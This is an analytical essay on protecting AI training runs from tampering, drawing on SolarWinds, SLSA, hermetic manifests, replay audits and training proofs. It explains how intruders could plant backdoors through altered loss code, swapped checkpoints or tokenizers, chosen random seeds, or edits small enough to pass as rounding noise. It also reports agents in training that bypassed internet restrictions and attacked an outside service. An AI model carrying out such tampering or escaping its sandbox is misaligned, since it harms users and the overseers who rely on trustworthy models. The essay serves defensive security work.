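The team also changed the training process. When the loss rose out of control, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed with a lower learning rate. They tightened the limit on the size of each update, briefly tried a different update procedure, and reset a setting that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero. They also installed a newer version of Megatron, the software that divides the model among the GPUs, partway through the run.

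The settings Meta chose at the start do not describe the process that produced OPT-175B. An auditor would need a declaration of every change made during the run, the checkpoint used for each restart, and the parts of the run the team discarded. In a comparable Orion build, engineers would have changed compilers halfway through and then gone back to an earlier point.

Later runs seem to need less human attention. Talk slides from sam.onl (2026) report that Llama 3 405B, a newer Meta model trained on about 16,000 GPUs, had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Automation handled 99% of them. Current runs may be even more automated.

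An extra restart would attract little attention in either run. During the OPT run, staff might also have mistaken an intruder's change to a setting or library for a colleague's unless they checked the logbook. In a highly automated run, manual changes are rarer and should be easier to notice. But each automatic restart reloads the training code without anyone watching, so an intruder could wait for a failure and then swap a file. The swap would leave evidence only if the restart software recorded a hash of the code it loaded.

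Training leaves evidence that compiling does not. Developers record the loss throughout a run and regularly test the model on text it has not trained on. In the OPT run, changes to the learning rate clearly affected the results of these tests, so crude tampering would probably show up too.

A well-designed backdoor might not cause a visible jump in the training loss. In most of the experiments on altered training runs, the resulting models performed almost as well on normal inputs as clean models did. An attacker who controls the code that computes the loss could also make it report only the loss for the normal task. Even a visible jump might seem innocent, because large runs produce jumps without any attacker. According to the slides from sam.onl, the loss spiked frequently during the training of the large language model BLOOM-176B, and increasingly often during the training of another,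 GLM-130B.

Saved checkpoints are probably more useful than loss curves, at least once someone has found the backdoor's trigger. An investigator could try the trigger on each checkpoint to find when the backdoor appeared, then examine what happened on the machines at that time. This would work only if the developer had kept the checkpoints where the intruder could not alter them. A compiler normally leaves no comparable series of working versions.

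Developers have often kept incomplete records of training runs, but nothing about training requires this. Software can log every restart, setting and code version, and a developer who logged all of these would have a more detailed history of a model than most companies have of a software build.

### Malware on the training machines

An intruder who alters a training run still has to break into a computer, run a program there and avoid discovery. Security staff can look for that program with the same tools they would use on a build server, without having to understand the model's weights.

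A long run may give defenders an advantage. Altered loss code has to be active while the model learns the backdoor, and the intruder may have to reinsert it after a restart. When a team replaces faulty machines, as Meta did during the OPT run, it also removes any malware that exists only on those machines.

Other kinds of tampering take much less time. An intruder can replace a stored checkpoint in one step, and the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues requires controlling the random numbers only at the start. Staff who examined the machines weeks later might find nothing.

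The SolarWinds investigation also started from the artifact. As far as the public record shows, monitoring of the build server did not reveal SUNSPOT, and investigators found it only after FireEye had found SUNBURST in Orion. A developer who suspected that a checkpoint had a backdoor might be unable to find it in the weights, and so might never have proof that the training machines needed a closer search.

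## Isolated and hermetic environments for training

Developers might never find a backdoor in the finished weights, which gives them more reason to protect the training run that produces them. Isolation keeps other jobs and people from influencing a run, and hermeticity keeps out undeclared inputs. Neither would have done much against SUNSPOT, which ran outside any build job and carried its own source file. Training runs give intruders more ways in than software builds do, so isolation and hermeticity can block more there, but they are also harder to achieve.

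### What isolation requires of a training cluster

SLSA forbids concurrent builds from influencing each other. In AI training, many jobs share a cluster, a group of machines that sometimes number in the thousands. A large job usually has its machines to itself, but it still shares the file system, the network and the scheduler (the software that assigns machines to jobs). A job that can write anywhere in the file system can replace another job's checkpoint without access to that job's machines. The simplest remedy is to give every job an account that can write only to its own folder. Developers can also remove some of what jobs share. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments.

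The platform must also prevent the job from accessing the signing key, since a job with the key could sign a false record of what it did. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that the software that records how a model was made has to run somewhere that the person who started the job does not control. But researchers often write the training script themselves and control everything the job does. The white paper therefore calls for reusable trainers, meaning standard training programs that support GPUs and similar chips.

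Hawkins found that the settings on cloud training machines frequently include credentials for other systems, such as the experiment-tracking server or the company's main data store. In one of his attacks, a data scientist's notebook (an interactive document for running code) contained a plain-text password that let the team into the tracking server. An intruder who takes over one badly configured job can therefore reach others that are properly separated from it. Hawkins recommends fetching credentials from a secrets manager when the code needs them, and giving each notebook only the permissions it needs.

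Debugging access is the most dangerous kind to leave open because a training job's memory holds the weights. Someone with a debugger could edit the model without altering any stored file. SLSA L3 allows remote access to a running build, but the platform must record every interaction that could influence the result. The first draft of SLSA also called for approval, logging and auditing of "privileged debugging interfaces". The current version lists those controls only as a possible basis for a future set of levels.

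Finally, each job needs fresh machines, so that malware left by one job cannot affect the next.

### Why training is hard to isolate

SLSA's guide for assessing build platforms includes the question of how long a compromised build environment could stay active. For an ordinary build, the answer may be a few minutes. A pretraining run can last for weeks, so even a machine that was new at the start becomes a long-lived server. Some standard advice doesn't suit such a long job. Hawkins suggests limiting how long code in a notebook may run, because an intruder's remote connection needs time, but the same limit would cut off training.

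A developer could instead move the job to fresh machines at regular intervals. If each move takes 20 minutes, one move a day would take up about 1.4% of the run's time, or 18 hours over 54 days. On thousands of GPUs, that is a significant but reasonable expense, and large runs already restart often after hardware failures.

However, fresh machines protect training less than they do a software build, because a checkpoint carries the effects of an attack from one machine to the next. SUNSPOT had to be present for every build because each build started from clean source code. If malware alters the loss on Monday and the platform destroys the machines that night, Tuesday's machines are clean but load weights that already contain part of the backdoor. Further training on clean data might weaken the backdoor, as it did in one experiment by Souly and colleagues, but a developer cannot rely on that.

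SLSA's rules forbid one build from influencing the environment of the next, but if a resumed training run counts as two builds, the checkpoint is an ordinary dependency of the second. A platform could therefore follow the rules and still pass on a backdoor in the checkpoint.

A checkpoint in the pickle format, which Hawkins exploited, can even carry the malware itself. Loading the model would then infect each fresh machine. A good solution, recommended by Chaudhuri and colleagues, is to replace pickle with SafeTensors, a format that stores the numbers without any code.

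GPUs also make training jobs harder to sandbox. A sandbox usually restricts a program by controlling its requests to the operating system. A training job needs fast access to its GPUs through a driver, which is complex and has high privileges on the host. The GPUs also exchange gradients with other machines, often over connections that bypass the operating system to save time. A sandbox designed for compilers doesn't control these routes, and controlling them could slow the training.

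Engineers may have to lower the learning rate or replace a faulty library while a training job is running, as Meta's team did with OPT-175B. In an isolated environment, they could still change a setting through a narrow interface that accepts only certain values and records who entered them, or they could stop the job, edit its configuration and start a new one from the last checkpoint. Both methods are slower than opening a command line on the machine. But a command line lets engineers change anything, and it is hard to turn a log of typed commands into a reliable list of what went into the model.

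Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, the internal system from which SLSA developed, is a relevant precedent. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that it prevents any one person from changing production code, or the configuration of a job that runs a service, without approval. A similar rule for training jobs would stop an intruder with one stolen account from changing a run alone. It would also require waking a second engineer to approve changes when the loss diverges at night.

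By August 2026, OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of untrusted code and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than only when a task needs them. Help Net Security reports that the higher standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. Many jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to upgraded environments.

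### Fixing the inputs in advance

A hermetic training job starts with a complete list of its inputs, each identified by something that cannot change, and the tools to do this for software already exist. Developers commonly package a training program with its libraries in a container image, which they often refer to by a label such as "latest". The label's owner can move it to a different image at any time, so a hermetic job refers to the image by its hash, which always identifies the same one. A lock file fixes the individual libraries by listing the exact version and hash of each, including their dependencies.

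These precautions would have helped against the malicious package that reached users of PyTorch's test versions in December 2022. A job that accepted only a package matching the genuine one's hash would have rejected it, and a job without network access could not have downloaded it. But a developer who generated a new lock file during the attack might have recorded the malicious package's hash, and every job using that file would then have installed the package.

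Datasets are larger, but hashing them does not take especially long. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte per second, it can hash a 10-terabyte dataset in just under three hours. A hundred cores could do it in under two minutes. Developers usually split a dataset this large into many files, so they can hash each file and then hash the list of hashes. The final hash covers the whole dataset, but each machine needs to check only the files it reads.

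The timing of the check matters more than the resources it uses. If the platform checks the dataset when the job starts and the job reads it over the following weeks, an intruder has weeks to swap a file. SUNSPOT used the same kind of gap, though a much shorter one. A better design loads each file into memory, hashes that copy and trains on the same copy, so a later change to the stored file has no effect.

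Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how finely to record a dataset. A developer could record only the dataset's address, which is easy but doesn't fix its contents, or build a structure of hashes that covers every example. The second option would show whether a particular document was in the training data, but it takes more work and storage. They are also considering using Croissant, a format for describing datasets, to make sure that the same data always gives the same hash. Some data, such as search logs that grow while people use the service, has no fixed version to hash. To use such data in a hermetic job, the developer would first have to save a fixed copy.

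### Google's manifest sandbox

Listing a training job's inputs is of limited use if the job can read unlisted ones undetected. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to find out what a job used, but only one also restricts what it can use.

One approach is to make the libraries that load data and save checkpoints record each file they handle. This misses files opened any other way, which a malicious program could exploit. Another approach is to search the storage system's logs, which are harder to evade because they record every file access regardless of the program. However, it is often difficult to tell which model an access belonged to, and by the time anyone reads the log, the job has already used the file.

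The remaining approach is an execution sandbox. Each job comes with a manifest that lists its inputs and outputs. The sandbox blocks access to anything outside the manifest and records every input and output. A job could not read data that someone added while it was running unless the manifest allowed it. If the sandbox also controlled the network, it would stop a compromised library from downloading more code.

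The sandbox would not stop every attack on training. It controls which files a job reads, so it would not block the attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that alters the loss computation if the altered code were in a library on the manifest. It also would not block the data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues, which reorders genuine examples.

Chaudhuri and colleagues present the sandbox as the ideal, not as something Google had already applied to all its training. It would work only if an organization required every job to run inside one. Elsewhere in the white paper, they call full sandboxing of training difficult and costly, and consider relying partly on storage logs instead. The logs would help investigators after an attack but would not keep undeclared inputs from reaching the model, which is the sandbox's main advantage.

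### The inputs to a small fine-tuning job

Even a small training job needs a long manifest. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters to decide whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund. It has 20,000 labeled complaints and trains on all of them three times, in batches of 32. In a short second stage, it uses reinforcement learning with a reward model to make the replies more polite.

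| Input | How to fix it | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Hash of every file | The run starts from a model that someone has altered |
| Program files that come with the checkpoint | Hash, after someone has read them | They run inside the job and can change it |
| Tokenizer | Hash of its vocabulary and rules | The same text becomes different numbers |
| Labeled complaints and prompts for the second stage | Hash of the final, cleaned files | Someone changes a label or adds an example |
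| Data-cleaning script and prompt template | Repository revision | The model sees different text from the same files |
| Training code | Repository revision | Someone alters the loss computation |
| Container image and libraries | Hashes instead of labels | The installer fetches a newer or false version |
| Learning rate, batch size and other settings | A configuration file in the repository | Nobody knows which values the job used |
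| Random seeds | Numbers chosen before the run | Someone picks an order of examples that suits them |
| Number and type of GPUs | An entry in the manifest | The calculations round differently |
| GPU driver and firmware | Versions fixed on the host | The container's hash does not cover them |
| Environment variables | A complete list of permitted values | A library changes its behavior without any change to its code |
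| Reward model and its settings | Hash of its files | The second stage rewards different answers |
| Test examples used to choose the final checkpoint | Hash | The company releases a different checkpoint |

A training job will not run without the base checkpoint, the training data and the code, but several of its other inputs are easy to miss because a library or the machine supplies them automatically.

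A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, and the model sees only the numbers. Suppose an intruder swaps the numbers for "approve" and "reject" in the tokenizer before training and restores the original file afterwards. The hash of the training data would still match, but the model would have learned from the number for "reject" wherever a label said "approve". Anyone using the model with the original tokenizer could then get reversed decisions. The company training the model would probably notice such a crude change in testing, but it shows how an intruder could change the training data's meaning without touching the data.

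Random seeds are easy to overlook because the job works without them. A seed is the starting number a program uses to generate a random-looking sequence, including the order of the training examples. The same seed and generator always give the same sequence, so an auditor could recompute it and check whether the job used the right order. This check would also expose the false random numbers in the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues. However, someone who chooses the seed can try many and keep a favorable one, so deriving the seed from something nobody controls is safer.

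The seed is not enough if the job stops halfway. The company's job has 625 batches in each pass through the data, so a failure after batch 1,000 comes 375 batches into the second pass. If the checkpoint holds only the weights, the resumed job might start the second pass again and show the model 12,000 complaints an extra time. A hermetic job therefore has to save its position in the data and the state of its random number generator along with the weights.

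A container includes most of the software a program needs but uses the host's operating system and GPU driver. The driver is easy to miss because two machines can run the same container with different drivers, and the record of the container will not show the difference.

For build parameters, SLSA suggests keeping long lists of commands in a configuration file in the source repository, so that anyone checking the build has to look only at the repository and revision. This advice also applies well to training settings. The company's learning rate, seeds and all the hashes in the table could go in one reviewed file.

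### Frozen datasets and live services

Pretraining on a frozen dataset is the kind of training best suited to a hermetic environment. The data exists before the run, and the model only has to predict the next token, which doesn't require the internet. The machines need to communicate with each other and with storage, but the developer can block all other connections. Isolating a large run takes more work than isolating a small one, but the problems are of the same kind.

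Reinforcement learning can be just as contained if the model answers fixed questions and a program on the same machine checks the answers. The model generates the answers during the run, but from inputs that were fixed beforehand. Containment becomes difficult when the model learns to use tools. A model learning to search the web may receive a different version of a page from one day to the next, and what it does with the page affects its score and then its weights. The website's owner, or anyone else who can alter the page, can therefore supply training data during the run.

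A stored copy of the web removes much of this problem. OpenAI intended its agent to use an offline copy for a search task, with no access to the live internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A copy with a fixed hash can be listed in the manifest like any other input. But it is likely to be incomplete and out of date, so it gives a model worse practice for searching the real web later.

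Restrictions on network access also have to hold against the model being trained, a problem that doesn't arise with a compiler. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in one of its training runs had reached an outside service despite restrictions on its internet access. If a run continues after such a breach, the model can learn from the outside service's replies, even though no manifest lists them.

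OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training should have no live internet access for now. The company describes three barriers: sandboxes that limit the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate the job from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through them. OpenAI also concluded from an earlier incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so it monitors the models as well.

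Any service inside the perimeter remains a possible way in or out. In its reinforcement learning guidelines of 29 September, OpenAI recommended attacking every service a model could touch during training, including the cache of web pages, to find weaknesses first. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommended keeping transcripts of what agents did in write-once storage, where a program can add a record but not change it later. If a developer allows live services, these transcripts could at least preserve the replies the model received. The run would not be hermetic, because nobody could have declared the replies beforehand, but an investigator could see what they were.

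### Poisoned data and compromised hosts

Pinning a dataset by hash does not make it safe, because a hermetic job would still accept any poisoned documents that were in the dataset when the hash was recorded. The job would also accept a pinned library with a hidden flaw, and pinning the library's version keeps out the update that repairs it.

The fixed record does become useful once someone discovers the poison. Investigators can search the exact data the model learned from, and the developer can find every other model trained on it. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly say that after an attack on the training platform, good records would show which models need analysis and retraining.

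A compromised host is worse because the checks run on it, as they would have in a hermetic build of Orion. In a training job, an intruder with administrator rights could change the data in memory after it has been checked, edit the weights on the GPU, or make the sandbox record false information.

Developers could also misunderstand what an isolated platform covers. SLSA L3 ensures only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", and it allows a build to send work to a machine outside the platform. Suppose a company starts training from a well-protected build service that has no GPUs, and the service passes the job to a separate GPU cluster. The build service could meet L3 and sign an accurate record of what it did, even though none of the L3 requirements applied to the machines that did the training. Anyone relying on the L3 label would have to check where the weights were computed.

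### Protecting the integrity of training and preventing theft

AI developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent model theft, and some of the same controls also make tampering harder. Monitoring for unusual outgoing traffic can help against theft, because a thief has to move a very large file out of the cluster. It helps less against a backdoor, because the attacker may need to bring in only a few lines of code, and the developer then distributes the altered model in its official release.

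Hawkins wrote different rules for detecting model theft and model replacement in his own attacks on Amazon SageMaker. The theft rule flags an account that lists the models, reads their descriptions and downloads files within 24 hours. The replacement rule flags the same steps plus an upload. A company that monitored only downloads might notice an intruder preparing to replace a model but would miss the replacement itself, and an intruder who already had a suitable file might not need to download anything. Hawkins also recommends checking the integrity of stored models, which theft protection alone would not require.

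SLSA and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) start from different concerns. SLSA focuses mainly on integrity, which it defines as protection against unauthorized modification, and secondarily on availability. OpenAI's framework aims to maintain the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of the company's critical assets, which include training data as well as model weights, so it treats tampering as a risk in principle.

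The framework's controls for unreleased weights include encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-person approval for access, and detailed logs. Encryption mainly prevents an outsider from reading a stolen file, and some forms of it don't reveal whether someone has altered the file. Multi-person approval can protect against both theft and tampering, but only if it covers writing checkpoints as well as reading or copying them. A training job automatically writes too many checkpoints for people to approve each one, so the developer would have to approve the job and then trust the platform to let only that job write checkpoints.

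OpenAI later changed its clusters for a different purpose, mostly to contain its own models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Tighter network limits and fewer standing privileges would also hinder a human intruder, though one with a stolen administrator account would start outside the sandbox. Better security logs might help more, since they could show who had access to a machine during a run.

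A capable model could also do the tampering. OpenAI lists the ability to insert subtle flaws into software that survive expert review among those that would put a model in the middle of three tiers for loss-of-control risk. Help Net Security reports that the company also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A model doing this work may need broad access to the training platform, and a sandbox built to contain the model in training would not restrict the security model.

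## Reproducing a training run to check it

A sandbox or a fixed list of inputs offers no protection if the machine that enforces it is compromised. Repeating the work on a different machine avoids that dependence, so an independent rebuild of Orion would have exposed SUNSPOT. A developer could in principle check a training run the same way. They would repeat it elsewhere with the same code, data, settings and random seed, then compare the hashes of the two checkpoints.

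Repeating a training run is expensive, and it usually gives different weights even if no one has tampered with either run. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, notes that this is likely even when the inputs, code, configuration and seed are the same. A difference between the hashes of the weights would therefore not show that anyone had tampered with the run.

### Why repeated runs differ

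The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Chen and colleagues exploited the same rounding in their compiler attack. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 correctly gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. The sum in the second brackets should be −99,999,999, but 32-bit numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000.

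A program that adds a list of numbers one after another makes the same rounding errors every time. A GPU divides the list among many small processing units that work at once. In the fastest method, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition, and therefore the rounding error, can vary between runs. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the variation in language-model training to such additions in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. They occur in the backward pass, the stage of a training step that computes the gradient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a related problem in which several GPUs send data to the same memory at once and the order of arrival can vary.

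The first differences are tiny but grow from step to step. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs with no other differences produce meaningfully different models. A retrained model may get some examples wrong that the earlier one got right.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains several more reasons that results can differ across hardware. A chip can compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding or with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Changing the number of GPUs may also change the order in which an ordinary data loader delivers the examples.

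Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility across different hardware. Determinism is enough for a rebuild if the second platform has the same chips and software as the first. But matching platforms may share a weakness, as SolarWinds' duplicate build systems might.

### What deterministic training costs

Engineers can make training deterministic by fixing the order of every addition. This slows the GPU because some units have to wait for others. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, has a deterministic mode that reduces the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that the units seldom wait, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. Both figures cover only one operation, so they overstate the effect on a whole training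 step.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, timed complete training steps while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, a method that trains only an adapter. Deterministic training with a record of every step took 13% longer than ordinary training on short texts and 50% longer on texts four times the length. Almost all of the extra time came from making training deterministic rather than from hashing and saving the records.

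DeepSeek makes the most ambitious claim, reporting deterministic GPU programs for its whole training process with "minimal performance overhead", although its account of them gives no figure for the overall slowdown. It wanted determinism mainly for debugging, so that engineers could reproduce a jump in the loss exactly and look for its cause. DeepSeek-V4 is the largest model here whose developer claims deterministic training, but DeepSeek's account doesn't describe any replay by an outsider. Qiang and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance, say that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. If so, some large developers may already be able to repeat parts of their own runs, at least on the same kind of machine.

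OPEN-1B went further but required far more resources. Gensyn, the company behind it, trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model from scratch on 400 billion tokens so that anyone could repeat its steps on different hardware and get bit-for-bit identical results. Its library of mathematical operations, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Where chips behave differently, RepOps limits them all to what the least capable one can do, so Nvidia's GPUs also round the tiniest numbers to zero.

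By Gensyn's own measurements, this made training about five times slower than a well-optimized PyTorch version on six machines with eight GPUs each, and 6.8 times slower on one machine. Gensyn's version did most of its work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic the PyTorch version used. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, Gensyn's version was more than twelve times slower on one machine. The comparison also excludes the time Gensyn spent hashing the model's state after every step, about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step. With hashing included, training on six machines was nearly seven times slower.

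Because of the slowdown, Gensyn could train OPEN-1B on only a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. A commercial developer would be unlikely to accept such a drop in performance, but might accept the smaller slowdown from making training deterministic on one type of GPU.

Reproducing a reinforcement learning run takes more than deterministic training steps, because one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. The two programs may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to make these probabilities match bit for bit, even when the programs divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. *Reproducibility is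 the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for deterministic text generation cut throughput by about 61.5%, and that a later version reduced the loss to about 34%. Engineers then extended that version to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The paper calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem". That seems right for the arithmetic, but a run that used a live website can be repeated only if someone saved the site's responses.

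### Replaying a segment between checkpoints

Saved checkpoints divide a training run into segments, so an auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole run. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved version. Different people can check different segments in any order. As in a hermetic job, each checkpoint must hold everything that affects the next step, including the weights and the position in the learning-rate schedule.

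The trainer must also finalize the records before learning which segments the auditor will check. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could train those segments correctly and cheat in the others. Xia and colleagues have the trainer link the records of all steps in a chain of hashes and hand over the final hash before the auditor draws steps at random. Changing a record afterward would change the final hash. They designed this for a customer who distrusts a fine-tuning company, but the same rule would help a developer whose own cluster has an intruder.

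A test of the method used a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint every five steps. The run had three planted faults: a false report of the loss at step 19, a false report of the size of the weight update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor's program drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. The program stopped there and never reached the skipped update. A separate check of step 51 did catch it. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

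In other tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. This required the same type of GPU and the same software.

The replay also has to run on machines the intruder doesn't control, or malware could tamper with it as it did with the original run. OPEN-1B gives auditors more independence because they can use their own Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers or ordinary processors.

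Such a replay is slow on a single device. At the speed Gensyn measured on an eight-GPU machine, one of those GPUs would need about 15 minutes for a typical step. Gensyn published a hash for every step but a checkpoint only for every hundredth, so someone checking a step in between would presumably have to start from the previous checkpoint. Replaying all 100 steps would take about a day. Gensyn's solution is to divide the audit among many people, each checking a few steps. But they would all depend on RepOps, a library Gensyn describes as proprietary. A backdoor in it could affect both the trainer and the auditors, and their hashes would still match.

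### How many segments an auditor has to replay

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and an intruder altered 10 of them. An auditor who replays 300 at random has roughly a 97% chance of missing any particular altered segment. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so the auditor finds at least one about 26% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 2,600 replays, or roughly a quarter of the original run's compute.

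Xia and colleagues give the exact formula:

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) ÷ C(*N*, *s*)

Here *N* is the number of segments, *k* the number altered, *s* the number replayed, and C(*N*, *s*) the number of ways to choose *s* segments from *N*. For a run of 10,000 segments it gives these results:

| Altered segments | Chance that 300 replays find at least one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
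| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |

A single altered segment of a training run is very hard to catch without repeating almost the whole run, because only that segment produces a mismatch when replayed. Later segments start from backdoored weights, but the training code processes them correctly, so an honest replay from the same starting point gives the same result. By contrast, rebuilding any one of the infected Orion releases would have exposed SUNSPOT.

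The number of segments an intruder has to alter depends on the attack. The altered loss computation that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested may need to run only near the end of training. An intruder who swaps a stored checkpoint creates one break in the run. The auditor can look for such breaks without any training by comparing the hash saved at the end of each segment with the hash loaded at the start of the next. If the intruder also falsified the saved hash, the swap would look like a single segment that ended with the wrong checkpoint, and replaying 300 random segments would again find it only 3% of the time.

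An auditor might improve the odds by choosing segments that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the weight update. In three 7-billion-parameter runs, the top 15% of the ranking included 9 of the 15 steps where they had quadrupled the learning rate. In three other runs, the top 15% included only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

The benefit varied accordingly when they timed audits of a smaller model. They set the number of checks so that each method had at least a 90% chance of drawing an altered step, using knowledge of which steps they had altered that a real auditor would not have. Compared with purely random choice, the ranking shortened the audit by 49% or 67% for the changed learning rates, depending on how many steps they had altered, but lengthened it by 38% for the skipped updates. A backdoor built to keep the loss normal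 would probably resemble the skipped updates, so the ranking could direct the auditor's effort to the wrong steps.

Always replaying the last few segments of the training run seems more promising, because a backdoor planted there is followed by little clean training that could weaken it. An intruder who knew this could plant the backdoor earlier, but would then need one that could survive the remaining training.

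### Fingerprints of every update

Replaying training in short segments requires frequent full checkpoints, which take a lot of storage. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead save a small fingerprint of the weights after every update and replay a random 1% of the updates while training continues. Their software computes the fingerprint by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the results. They prove that a change to only a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint, which makes it hard for an intruder to make such a change unnoticed between updates.

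Tests of the system used models with up to 2.02 billion parameters. In the main performance tests, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected false training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

However, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run. An attack confined to one update would have only a 1% chance of being replayed, and an intruder would have to alter about 300 updates before the chance of discovery reached 95%. The fingerprints don't solve this, because they show that each update started where the last one ended but not that the update was correct.

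The faster version of the system also assumes that an attacker with full control of the training program cannot forge or modify a scrambled piece of software running beside it. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and intruders with months of access to a cluster would have plenty of time to try to break it.

### Why tolerance for rounding leaves room for tampering

The simplest way to handle numerical noise is to accept a replay that comes close to the original run. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, works this way. The trainer saves intermediate states, and a verifier repeats selected intervals of training, preferring those in which the weights changed most. The verifier accepts a result if it is close enough to the saved state.

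Xia and colleagues cite *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023), an analysis focused on attacks, to warn that an attacker can stay within the tolerance at every check and still shift the model gradually. If the verifier allows a difference of *d* in each segment, 10,000 segments could in the worst case move the weights by 10,000 × *d* in a direction the attacker chose.

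A newer method, *OVIG* (2026), compares gradients and bases the allowed difference on how much honest replays on other hardware differ. The trainer doesn't have to slow down training to make it deterministic, and the auditor doesn't need the same GPU. But an attacker can still hide changes smaller than the allowed difference.

The best measurement of how much tampering can go unnoticed comes from quantized models. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) used different builds of the same program to convert a 1.5-billion-parameter model to lower precision, then compared the differences between the results with deliberate edits. When a verifier had to allow for the variation across all the environments they tested, an attacker could make about two million small edits, just under 0.2% of the weights examined, that were not distinguishable from that variation.

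A targeted attacker can alter a model's behavior by changing a small fraction of its weights. Liu and Tsai made small changes to only the weights that represent a single token, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the edits, though comparing hashes would have. The same method failed on another prompt, so an attacker could not rely on it everywhere. Liu and Tsai edited a finished file, not a training segment, but their results show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

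Several projects have therefore tried to remove the noise. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed controlling the differences between GPUs so that an auditor could repeat training exactly. Their approach is "optimistic", meaning that people accept the result unless an auditor challenges it. Verde, published in 2025 by a group that included several of OPEN-1B's creators, uses a referee. Two or more parties do the same computation, and if their answers differ, the referee settles the dispute by recomputing only the part on which they disagree. This works only if honest parties always get identical results, so Verde introduced RepOps to ensure that they do. At least one party must also be honest. If two training clusters had the same malware, their answers would match and the referee would not check them.

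Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method in 2023 that does not replay the training steps. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data the trainer claims to have used. According to Liu and Sharma, this is reasonably fast but does not reliably detect extra data that the trainer did not declare, because the declared data leaves its traces either way. This is a serious weakness against poisoning that works by adding undeclared data.

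### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing the data or weights. If the trainer proves every update, an intruder cannot escape detection by altering only one, as they could if the auditor checked only a sample of updates. To stop the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers.

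Such proofs take a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite zkDL, a system published in 2025, which takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. OPEN-1B is about 160 times that size and needed 80,957 updates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than using a finished model because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next. Recent work has concentrated on fine-tuning small adapters, where most of the weights stay fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how to combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run.

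The same paper describes a kind of proof that takes less computation but shows only that a finished checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chose. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this idea to large language models. Such a proof would do little against a planted backdoor, because a developer could give a valid proof that a backdoored checkpoint had an excellent score.

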